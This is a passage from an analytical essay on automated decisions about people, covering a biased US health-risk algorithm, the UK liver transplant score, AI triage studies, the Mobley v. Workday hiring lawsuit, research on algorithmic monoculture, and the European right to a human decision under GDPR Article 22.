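To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These often-quoted figures rely on knowing how ill everyone was, which software can only estimate. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. A better target would therefore have nearly doubled the share in practice,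 but left it well below the simulated 46.5%.

Human review helped very little. The doctors could see information from their patients' records, and 19.2% of the people who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that may be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

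### How one design choice reached millions of people

By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms and What Can Be Done About It?* reports that Obermeyer said the one tool in the study affected tens of millions of people a year, and that nobody had caught the flaw, including the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors.

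A hospital couldn't have avoided the problem just by changing supplier. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Competing companies had separate models but made the same assumption about what to predict, so their errors could still affect the same patients. Many doctors choosing patients without software would have made mistakes, and some would have been prejudiced, but they wouldn't all have ranked patients by their expected medical costs for the next year.

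The same uniformity made the flaw easy to confirm and to reduce. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed what it predicted to a mixture of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Getting the same improvement from doctors would have required changing the habits of thousands of them.

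But this was a test on past data, and the researchers still hoped to include the change in a future version of the product. A correction spreads quickly only if the company releases it and its customers install it.

None of this is a reason to keep software out of the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues' remedy was a better model, and their evidence suggests that returning the decision to doctors would have been a poor substitute.

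### The British liver score

In March 2018 the UK replaced its regional system for allocating most livers from brain-dead donors with a national one. For each liver, a computer uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how long each suitable patient would live with and without the transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score.

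The score puts younger patients at a disadvantage, even though they have more years to gain, because it counts only the next five years (1,826 days). The designers chose this limit because they did not have longer follow-up data readily available. The table gives the model's median predictions for patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit.

| Age of patient | Days of life without a transplant | Days of life with a transplant | Benefit score |
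|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |

Both groups come close to the five-year maximum with a transplant, so the score depends almost entirely on how soon they would die without one. Suppose the older patient would live 12 years with a new liver and the younger one 30. The older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger one about 28, which would reverse their ranking.

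The five-year limit is easier to defend than it may seem, because a patient who can survive for two years may get a later liver, while one with nine months left probably won't. Treating the more urgent patient first may therefore save both. But this argument supports ranking by urgency, which the old system already did. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the new system's main advantage.

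Waiting also causes harm that the score leaves out. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, one person describes spending the second year on the list napping on the sofa, too ill to work. Another, who received a liver transplant at 27, had planned how to end their life if things got worse.

A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Another fault arose because the designers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. The computer predicted that, other things being equal, a patient would survive longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it. Cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years, and NHS Blood and Transplant revised the model in 2022.

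The Financial Times reported in 2023 on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. Her doctors couldn't override it and she couldn't appeal. Health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it when she asked for an explanation. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That claim was too strong, since NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. But younger patients were still waiting longer. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits for younger patients* cites a BBC report of NHS figures that put the average difference between them and patients over 60 at 156 days.

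Meredith had good reason to complain that nobody would answer for the decision, but having a surgeon choose each recipient personally wouldn't be the only way to satisfy her. An official review of the scheme recommended an appeals process, a calculator that would let patients see their scores, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. PSC Support, a charity representing people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed all three in its September 2025 response, *NLOS*.

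Hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support says some doctors have used this freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The group wants hospitals to keep this freedom until a new national system has proved fair. This is a performance objection, because someone who thought only a person should choose wouldn't set that end date.

A correction to a single national formula can spread as fast as the original mistake, but only if the organisation in charge has the staff and computer systems to make the change. The American software was corrected quickly, and in May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, by setting its weight to zero. But PSC Support complains that other changes had waited more than five years after experts agreed on them.

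Some critics object more to the score's aim than to its mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients found the bias against the young especially unfair because younger patients are often born with their liver disease, while older patients more often get it from drinking. No committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking, so a formula tends to leave such things out. Whether what a patient deserves should count at all is a moral question, but a panel of doctors would have to answer it too.

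### The fear of being treated as average

Much of the demand for individual consideration may be a worry about accuracy. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, report that people resist medical AI partly because of "uniqueness neglect", the expectation that it will overlook their unique characteristics and circumstances. Participants who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant. The effect went away when the experimenters described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision, or when the patient was someone else.

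These results are hard to explain if people are defending a principle. Anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to decide about patients should object even when the patient is a stranger or the machine's care is "personalised". The participants seem to have feared mainly that a machine would misjudge their own case.

The experiments generally compared a human and an AI that performed equally well. Participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply to critics that they claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. They argue that people weigh this reluctance against other considerations rather than treating it as decisive.

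People may also overestimate what they would learn from a human. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in experiments with 2,699 people that they think they understand doctors' decisions better than they do. A doctor can give a family convincing reasons without knowing exactly what determined the decision. Doctors can also answer for a choice by apologising or losing their licence, but their explanations may be worth less than they seem.

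### Copying a trusted medic

Battlefield medics sometimes have more casualties than they can treat, and two good medics may disagree about whom to treat first. In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called In the Moment to study such decisions, for which there is "often no single right answer" (DARPA, 2022). When experts disagree about the right choice, researchers can't judge an algorithm by accuracy alone. Instead, they identify the attributes that guide trusted people's decisions, build software that matches those attributes, and test whether other people would delegate decisions to it.

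Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the program's goal as algorithms "aligned with key decision-making attributes of trusted humans". If one medic would treat the worst injured first and another would start with those most likely to survive, the software could follow either.

DARPA planned to study small military units first and then disasters with mass casualties. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and instead broadened to cybersecurity and to delegating decisions with no human in the loop. Kitware says its software matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned more trust than the models it was compared with. McVay reports in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that closer alignment predicted trust, and that alignment on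 several attributes at once predicted willingness to delegate.

These results should matter to anyone who fears that a machine would have the wrong priorities. They matter less to someone who wants a person to answer for the choice, because software that copies a medic's priorities can't answer to a dead soldier's parents, though the officer who deployed it could, as with autonomous weapons. In addition, willingness to delegate measures what people will accept, and they may accept something they shouldn't.

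If an army succeeded in using AI to copy its most admired medic's judgment into every unit, it would copy that medic's blind spots too. At present, a casualty whom one medic would wrongly leave until last might do better with another.

### How well AI ranks emergency patients

In the largest recent test, reported in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of clinical notes drawn from 228,104 emergency visits and asked which child was the more urgent case. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the difference in urgency was larger, which is reassuring because mistakes would matter most in those cases. But the 73% figure means little without a comparison to nurses given the same notes. GPT-5-mini was also a small model, and much stronger ones were available by the end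 of 2026.

The right triage decision is hard to determine. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic's *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with nurses and doctors, and treated the ratings of paediatric specialists as correct. Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues' *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (2025), a study of 138 patients in Riyadh, had a senior doctor settle any disagreement between the physicians and ChatGPT. Software can't beat the specialists who set the standard in tests like these, because any difference from their judgment counts as an error. The Riyadh study also left out patients who needed immediate resuscitation, for whom the stakes are highest.

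Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used both expert opinion and the eventual severity of each case as standards. Outcomes are the more independent standard, but treatment changes them. Narayanan and colleagues describe an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model would have stopped giving them the treatment that kept them alive.

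Many tests of AI triage use old records. For example, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several language models on 39,375 past patients. This is a safe and cheap way to compare models, but a record contains only what the staff noticed and wrote down, so it can't show whether software would have spotted a child turning grey in the waiting room. Evidence like this could justify using AI as a second opinion, but it doesn't yet support the claim that hospitals lose lives by keeping nurses in charge.

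### If refusing the machine costs lives

The liver score comes closer to supporting that claim. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saved more lives than the previous system. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the years before the change and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of the later years. The country also began sharing livers nationally when it adopted the score, so it is hard to tell how much the score contributed.

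Suppose a better score cut such losses by three percentage points compared with any human panel. About 950 adults join the list for a planned transplant each year, so the score would save nearly 30 more of them. Someone who still insisted on a human panel would have to accept those additional deaths or say how many would change their mind.

An objector might answer that letting people die isn't the same as killing them, and that a health service may refuse to save lives by wrongful means. Many people reasonably take this view of harvesting organs from an unwilling donor. But that donor has an obvious complaint, and it is less clear who could complain about a machine that ranks patients correctly. The patient ranked second misses out on a liver, but a perfect human panel would also have given it to the patient ranked first.

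The objector also can't bear the consequences alone. Most doctors will respect an adult's principled refusal of a blood transfusion, even if the patient dies as a result. But a transplant list has a single order, so a patient can't choose a human ranking without imposing it on everyone else on the list, including people who would rather be ranked by the machine and live.

Fewer patients would die if software ranked them while people set its aims, tested it, heard appeals and answered for the results. This arrangement should satisfy most people who want someone to be accountable. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a person must consider each patient before one of them gets the liver, but a human panel might not manage that either. NHS Blood and Transplant had 781 people on its liver transplant list at the end of March 2025. If blood group and size ruled out three-quarters of them, a panel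 with an hour to decide would have about 18 seconds for each of the rest.

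## Hiring by shared software

Unlike a patient on a national transplant list, an applicant turned down by one employer can usually try another. But the second application is less likely to succeed if both employers use the same software. A lawsuit in California concerns hiring software that thousands of employers use.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, which makes personnel software, and that all of them rejected him. One job closely matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that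 its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin 2024) that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent if they delegate the job of rejecting applicants to it. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The surviving claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

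In May 2025 Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period at issue, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. The group covers only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. She added that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" to the people affected.

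Two rulings in 2026 mostly went against Workday. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she let claims under California law go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools in California. She also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). Hughes alleges that such software can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of illness.

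On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They cited a Workday witness who said that more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers went through its recruiting system in 2024, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) from Dayton's BIN 1340. On 10 November Workday asked her to deny the request and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

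A hundred rejections in a row are weaker evidence of unfair software than they seem. By the plaintiffs' figures, about one application in 13 led to an offer. At that rate, roughly one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance. For someone with a 2% chance of an offer on each application, the probability is 13%. Among millions of applicants, many would have a record like Mobley's even if the software were fair.

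Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises a more specific reply from Workday, that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This would count against the plaintiffs if true, but most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the two groups of employers could look alike even if the tools had moderately worsened older people's chances. Comparing older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would give much better evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't do this, because the data contain no ages.

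### Discrimination and exclusion

The claim of discrimination is a performance objection because it would no longer apply if the tool judged everyone accurately and fairly. The claim would be just as serious if only one employer used a biased tool.

The case doesn't depend on whether it is wrong for a machine to reject people. Mobley cites the rejection in the middle of the night as evidence that software made the decision, not as an insult in itself. Lin wrote that if an employer had chosen all the criteria, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet program that the employer used to sort applicants by age. She also held that applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't show that they would have got the job, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. That is an objection in principle, but it would also apply to a prejudiced human recruiter.

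Mobley could also complain that one company's software screened him for more than 100 jobs, though this isn't among his legal claims. If a recruiter at one firm had disliked his CV, he could still have tried the other firms. This objection is about the scale of harm, although the harm builds up in one person's life before it does so across the workforce.

Shared software also affects whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion. Lin let Mobley's group go ahead because Workday's software was allegedly a "unified policy" whose effect on older applicants could be proved for all of them or for none. Workday answers that the three disputed tools come from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only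 as each customer configures them. If so, the plaintiffs have a weaker case for suing together, and critics have less reason to worry about shared errors.

### Five employers with one model

Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, all five reject a given good applicant with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they instead share one model that scores each applicant once from the same CV, an arrangement called algorithmic monoculture, anyone wrongly rejected by one employer is rejected by all five, so the probability is 30%. Out of 10,000 good applicants, about 24 would get no offers in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so none would notice anything unusual in its own records.

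The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anybody, as they explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). If a café owner rejects every CV in an ugly font, the applicant can go to the café next door. Arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, controls a broad range of opportunities. The same arbitrary reason then shuts the applicant out of all of them, and a font can't justify a loss of that size. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people don't lose every time.

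Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared software needn't leave more people out of work. When the top candidate takes the first job, the next employer consults the same ranking and hires the runner-up. In the example above, the five independent employers would together make offers to 9,976 of the 10,000 applicants. But if they have only 7,000 jobs to fill, 3,000 applicants will be left without one whether or not the employers share software, though sharing it can change which applicants those are.

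They also doubt that monoculture is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to shut out a whole racial group or everyone of one sex. Monoculture would be more likely to do so if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group. But if none were, only a mixture could shut out a group, through bad luck. Discrimination is also easier to find when one ranking decides everything, as it was with COMPAS.

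This answer works well for jobs but poorly for loans or parole, where there is no fixed number to hand out and a shared error can mean more refusals. Even with jobs, going without one for a year is different from going without one every year. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, but depression may last for decades, and a gap in a CV gets longer with every rejection. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in a 2016 book. Behm kept failing to get jobs, then learned that all the employers were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Mobley makes a similar allegation about the personality tests he had to take.

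### How employers can lose by using better software

Monoculture may harm employers as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

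Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, using a standard model of imperfect ranking in which a recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the best candidate gets no job whenever the algorithm ranks them last, which happens 12.7% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the best candidate gets no job only when both recruiters separately make mistakes, which happens 11.6% of the time. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but the second firm to hire gains more from an independent ranking than from using the same one again.

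The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also occurs only when the algorithm is just somewhat better than the recruiters, since everyone gains from a nearly perfect one. In another standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference.

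Later work has made the danger to employers look smaller still. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market of a certain kind can lose and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms that simply follow the algorithm all interview the same people, and that results can improve drastically if they take into account that their competitors have the same list. Applicants may even benefit from monoculture. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), firms hire weaker candidates under it, but applicants on average end up at firms they like better, because someone with a high score gets offers everywhere and can choose. The objection to shared hiring software because of its scale is therefore stronger when it is about the people shut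 out than when it is about the quality of the workforce.

### How often everyone rejects the same person

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Creel, proposed a way to measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They count how often every model in a group fails the same person, and divide that by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For the five employers the expected rate is 0.24%, so if all five rejected the same 3% of good applicants, the ratio would be about 12. In tests on standard datasets, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Building different models on the same large pre-trained model had less consistent effects.

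In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial products across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found people whom every available product got wrong. When one product improved, it mostly improved for people whom a competitor already got right, and rarely for those whom every product got wrong. None of these products screened job applicants, so the study doesn't show how many people hiring software shuts out, but it suggests that buying from different suppliers gives less protection than one might hope.

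Research on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, partly on a task that involved screening CVs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study. If the pattern has continued, employers now make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are the same ones their competitors make.

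Some shared errors have nothing to do with the applicant's merits. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that language models tend to favour CVs they generated. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who had written their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own. This bias is close to Creel and Hellman's idea of an arbitrary reason. It does little damage at one firm, but if most employers used the same model, people who write their own CVs would be at a disadvantage almost everywhere.

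Workday says that its customers' recruiters decide whom to reject. That would keep employers from repeating the software's errors only if the recruiters often disagreed with it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose candidates with the help of a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Busy recruiters who see "low" next to a name may not disagree much more often, and recruiters who all see the same rating are not judging the candidate independently.

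### The claim to be considered by a person

Someone might object to software rejecting applicants whether or not it makes errors. An applicant asks other people to take them on as a colleague, and on this view those people owe the applicant a look before saying no, even if software would reject exactly the same candidates. The objection is intrinsic because it applies as much to one refusal at one shop as to millions of refusals through Workday.

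Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some people may value human consideration for its own sake, and report that Creel takes no position on this. They think such consideration will often be worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if that person gets no interview and never learns that anyone read the application. But we can owe people things that do them no good. Most people think, for example, that it is wrong to break a promise to a friend even if the friend will never find out.

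A bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone thinks employers owed applicants this before they used software. A manager may stop reading after finding a good candidate, or hire a friend's daughter without advertising the job. If it is acceptable to leave an application unread, it is hard to see why having a machine read it would be wrong. Duff's argument about blame doesn't help here either, since rejecting an applicant doesn't condemn them.

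The objection is more convincing if it starts from what the employer asks for. A company that makes people spend an hour on a personality test, and then has nobody look at the results of those who fail, gives them no attention in return for their time. This seems discourteous, especially when the applicant badly needs the work. Asking for essays and throwing them away unread would also be discourteous, even if no machine were involved, so the employer probably owes applicants some attention in proportion to their effort, rather than protection from machines as such.

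Employers may reply that they get too many applications to read. About 356 million went through Workday in 2024, and spending five minutes on each would take about 30 million hours, or a year's work for some 16,500 people. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so each would need between one and two extra recruiters on average, though a large retailer would need many more than a small firm. The cost is substantial but not absurd. Someone who accepts the objection could reasonably ask employers to pay it, whereas someone who cares only about good hiring would want to know whether the five minutes led to better hires.

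### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested job interviews conducted by AI at a recruitment firm that was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI that spoke to them, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after evaluating the interview and the applicant's score on a standardised test.

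| Result | Effect of the AI interview |
|---|---|
| Job offers | 12% more (from 8.7% to 9.7% of applicants) |
| People who started work | 18% more |
| People still in the job after 30 days | 17% more |

Professional recruiters had predicted the AI would do worse, but the transcripts suggest it drew out more of the information that matters for hiring. The retention figure is easy to misread because it counts people still in the job as a share of everyone who applied. The number who started work rose by about the same amount, so each new employee was roughly as likely to stay as before. This is still a good result for the firm, because the AI interviews led to more hires.

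Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. Among those who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and people with lower test scores were more likely to do so.

Most applicants who could freely choose a human interviewer accepted an interview with a machine, which is some evidence against the idea that applicants commonly feel wronged by a machine. An objector can say that these applicants were mistaken about how they deserved to be treated, but that is an uncomfortable thing to tell tens of thousands of people looking for work.

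The applicants' preference for the AI interview doesn't settle the matter. A person still made every hiring decision, so applicants gave up only a conversation with a recruiter, and they might have chosen differently if the AI had also decided whom to hire. Many may have chosen the AI because it was convenient or because they expected an easier interview. People can also give up something they are owed. If four out of five diners don't want an itemised bill, the fifth is still entitled to one, and 22% of the applicants who could choose asked for a human. Preferences count more against an objector who says that machine interviews hurt or insult people than against one who thinks an employer has a duty regardless of what applicants want, though the second objector needs some other reason to believe in the duty.

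The experiment provides little evidence about exclusion because it involved only one recruitment firm using one AI interviewer. It couldn't show what would happen to a person with an unusual accent or a stammer if every call centre in the country used the same one. An applicant might happily choose the AI each time and still be excluded by it.

### Different remedies

Dealing with exclusion requires measuring it first. An audit of a single employer can find discrimination but can't find people whom every employer rejects. Finding them requires records from many employers, which in Workday's case are on its own systems. Workday's contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data without a court order, so regulators would probably need legal power to obtain the records. They would also have to distinguish good applicants whom the software keeps misjudging from people whom any sensible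 recruiter would reject.

If the audit found a problem, employers could use more varied models or add some randomness near the cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan quote a more drastic proposal from Creel and Hellman, to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. More variety could make rankings less accurate, though. Hedden and Raghavan point out that combining many algorithms into one can give rankings at least as accurate as using them separately. Employers who want the best staff should like the combined algorithm, but it would bring back a single list, and the people at the bottom of it would be ranked last by every employer.

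Using five different models would not satisfy an applicant who thinks a person should consider them. That applicant wants a human interviewer, or at least a human reader, and European law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. But human interviewers at every firm do little to prevent exclusion if the shared software decides who gets an interview, or if the interviewers all defer to its score.

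Employers could partly address both objections by having recruiters interview a random sample of the people the software rejects. Some applicants whom every model underrates would get a chance, and employers would learn how often the software had been wrong. But if recruiters interviewed 2% of rejected applicants, the other 98% would still have had no answer from a person.

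## The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. Derek Mobley could have invoked this right if he had applied for those jobs in Paris or Berlin, but he doesn't have it in California. Article 22 looks like an intrinsic objection written into law because it applies even when the software is right, but its drafters' reasons and the exceptions they allowed make it harder to classify.

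### From a French scandal to Article 22

In 1974 Le Monde revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link the state's files on every French citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to a 1978 law whose first article requires computing to serve the citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights or privacy. The second article forbade judges to base any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Under this law, a French judge couldn't have given a COMPAS score any weight, but a bank could have used a similar score if it also considered other information.

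The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive obliged every member state to pass a law like this, but in the weaker form, which covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Italy kept a stricter rule for its courts and gave people a right to object to automated decisions by private companies. Hardly anyone used these rights. Huq mentions a single German decision, which held that the right didn't cover credit scoring, and quotes the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who called the right a "house of cards".

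Huq also writes that there is little evidence of what concerns led to the 1995 rule, but the European Commission gave two explanations. In 1990 it worried that powerful institutions were using extensive profiles to make decisions about people, and that someone judged only by their "data shadow" loses any influence over the decision. In 1992 it worried that a computer's output looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and stop taking responsibility. The GDPR's 2016 preamble is mostly about errors and discrimination.

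None of these passages mentions dignity, now the usual philosophical defence of the right. The 1990 worry comes closest, because a person can lose their say in a decision even when the profile is accurate. But it is also about the power of large institutions, like the worry about SAFARI, and that part would matter much less if only one small shop kept profiles. The 1992 explanation is mainly about performance, since trusting a computer too much does little damage if the computer is always right.

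### What the article allows

Under Article 22's three exceptions, software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still present their views, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

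The consent exception is compatible with the view that automated decisions are wrong in themselves, because people can often waive what others owe them, though someone who badly needs a flat may not feel free to refuse. The contract exception is harder to reconcile with that view. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to refuse someone a loan, a great enough need could still justify it, but a lender's need to process applications faster does not seem great enough.

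The article also does little to limit the scale of harm. It applies to a landlord who lets software choose one tenant, but perhaps not to a ministry that shows the same score to 500 clerks who nearly always follow it. Since the GDPR doesn't cover criminal justice or national security, the article doesn't protect a defendant like Loomis or the target of an autonomous weapon.

### Two judgments about credit

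The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid the article by adding a clerk at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency with data on about 68 million people. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

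The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a number it hadn't calculated. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies must obey it even if nobody complains.

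The same reasoning could apply to hiring software if employers reject nearly everyone it ranks low. But the Court didn't say how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German judges who referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so it is open to argument whether the ruling covers a lender that overrides one score in five.

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check had rated her credit too weak. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled, as Loomis in Wisconsin was not, to an explanation of which data the company had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the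 disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court wanted people to have explanations so that they could contest decisions effectively. This is a good answer to performance objections. It is a weaker answer to the objection that a person should have made the decision, because software can also produce the explanation.

### Britain loosens the rule and the EU hesitates

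Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies and public bodies may now let software alone make most decisions with significant effects, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision with only a token reviewer should still count as solely automated.

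For most purposes, Britain has replaced a limited right to a human decision with a right to appeal to a human. This may not be much of a loss for people who fear mistakes, but those who think a person should decide from the start have lost a general rule that already had broad exceptions.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Regulators currently read the contract exception narrowly, so a company can't rely on it if a less intrusive method would work. The Commission wanted the exception to apply even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. An intrinsic objector would first ask whether a person could have made the decision, so the amendment would have removed the part of the article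 closest to that view.

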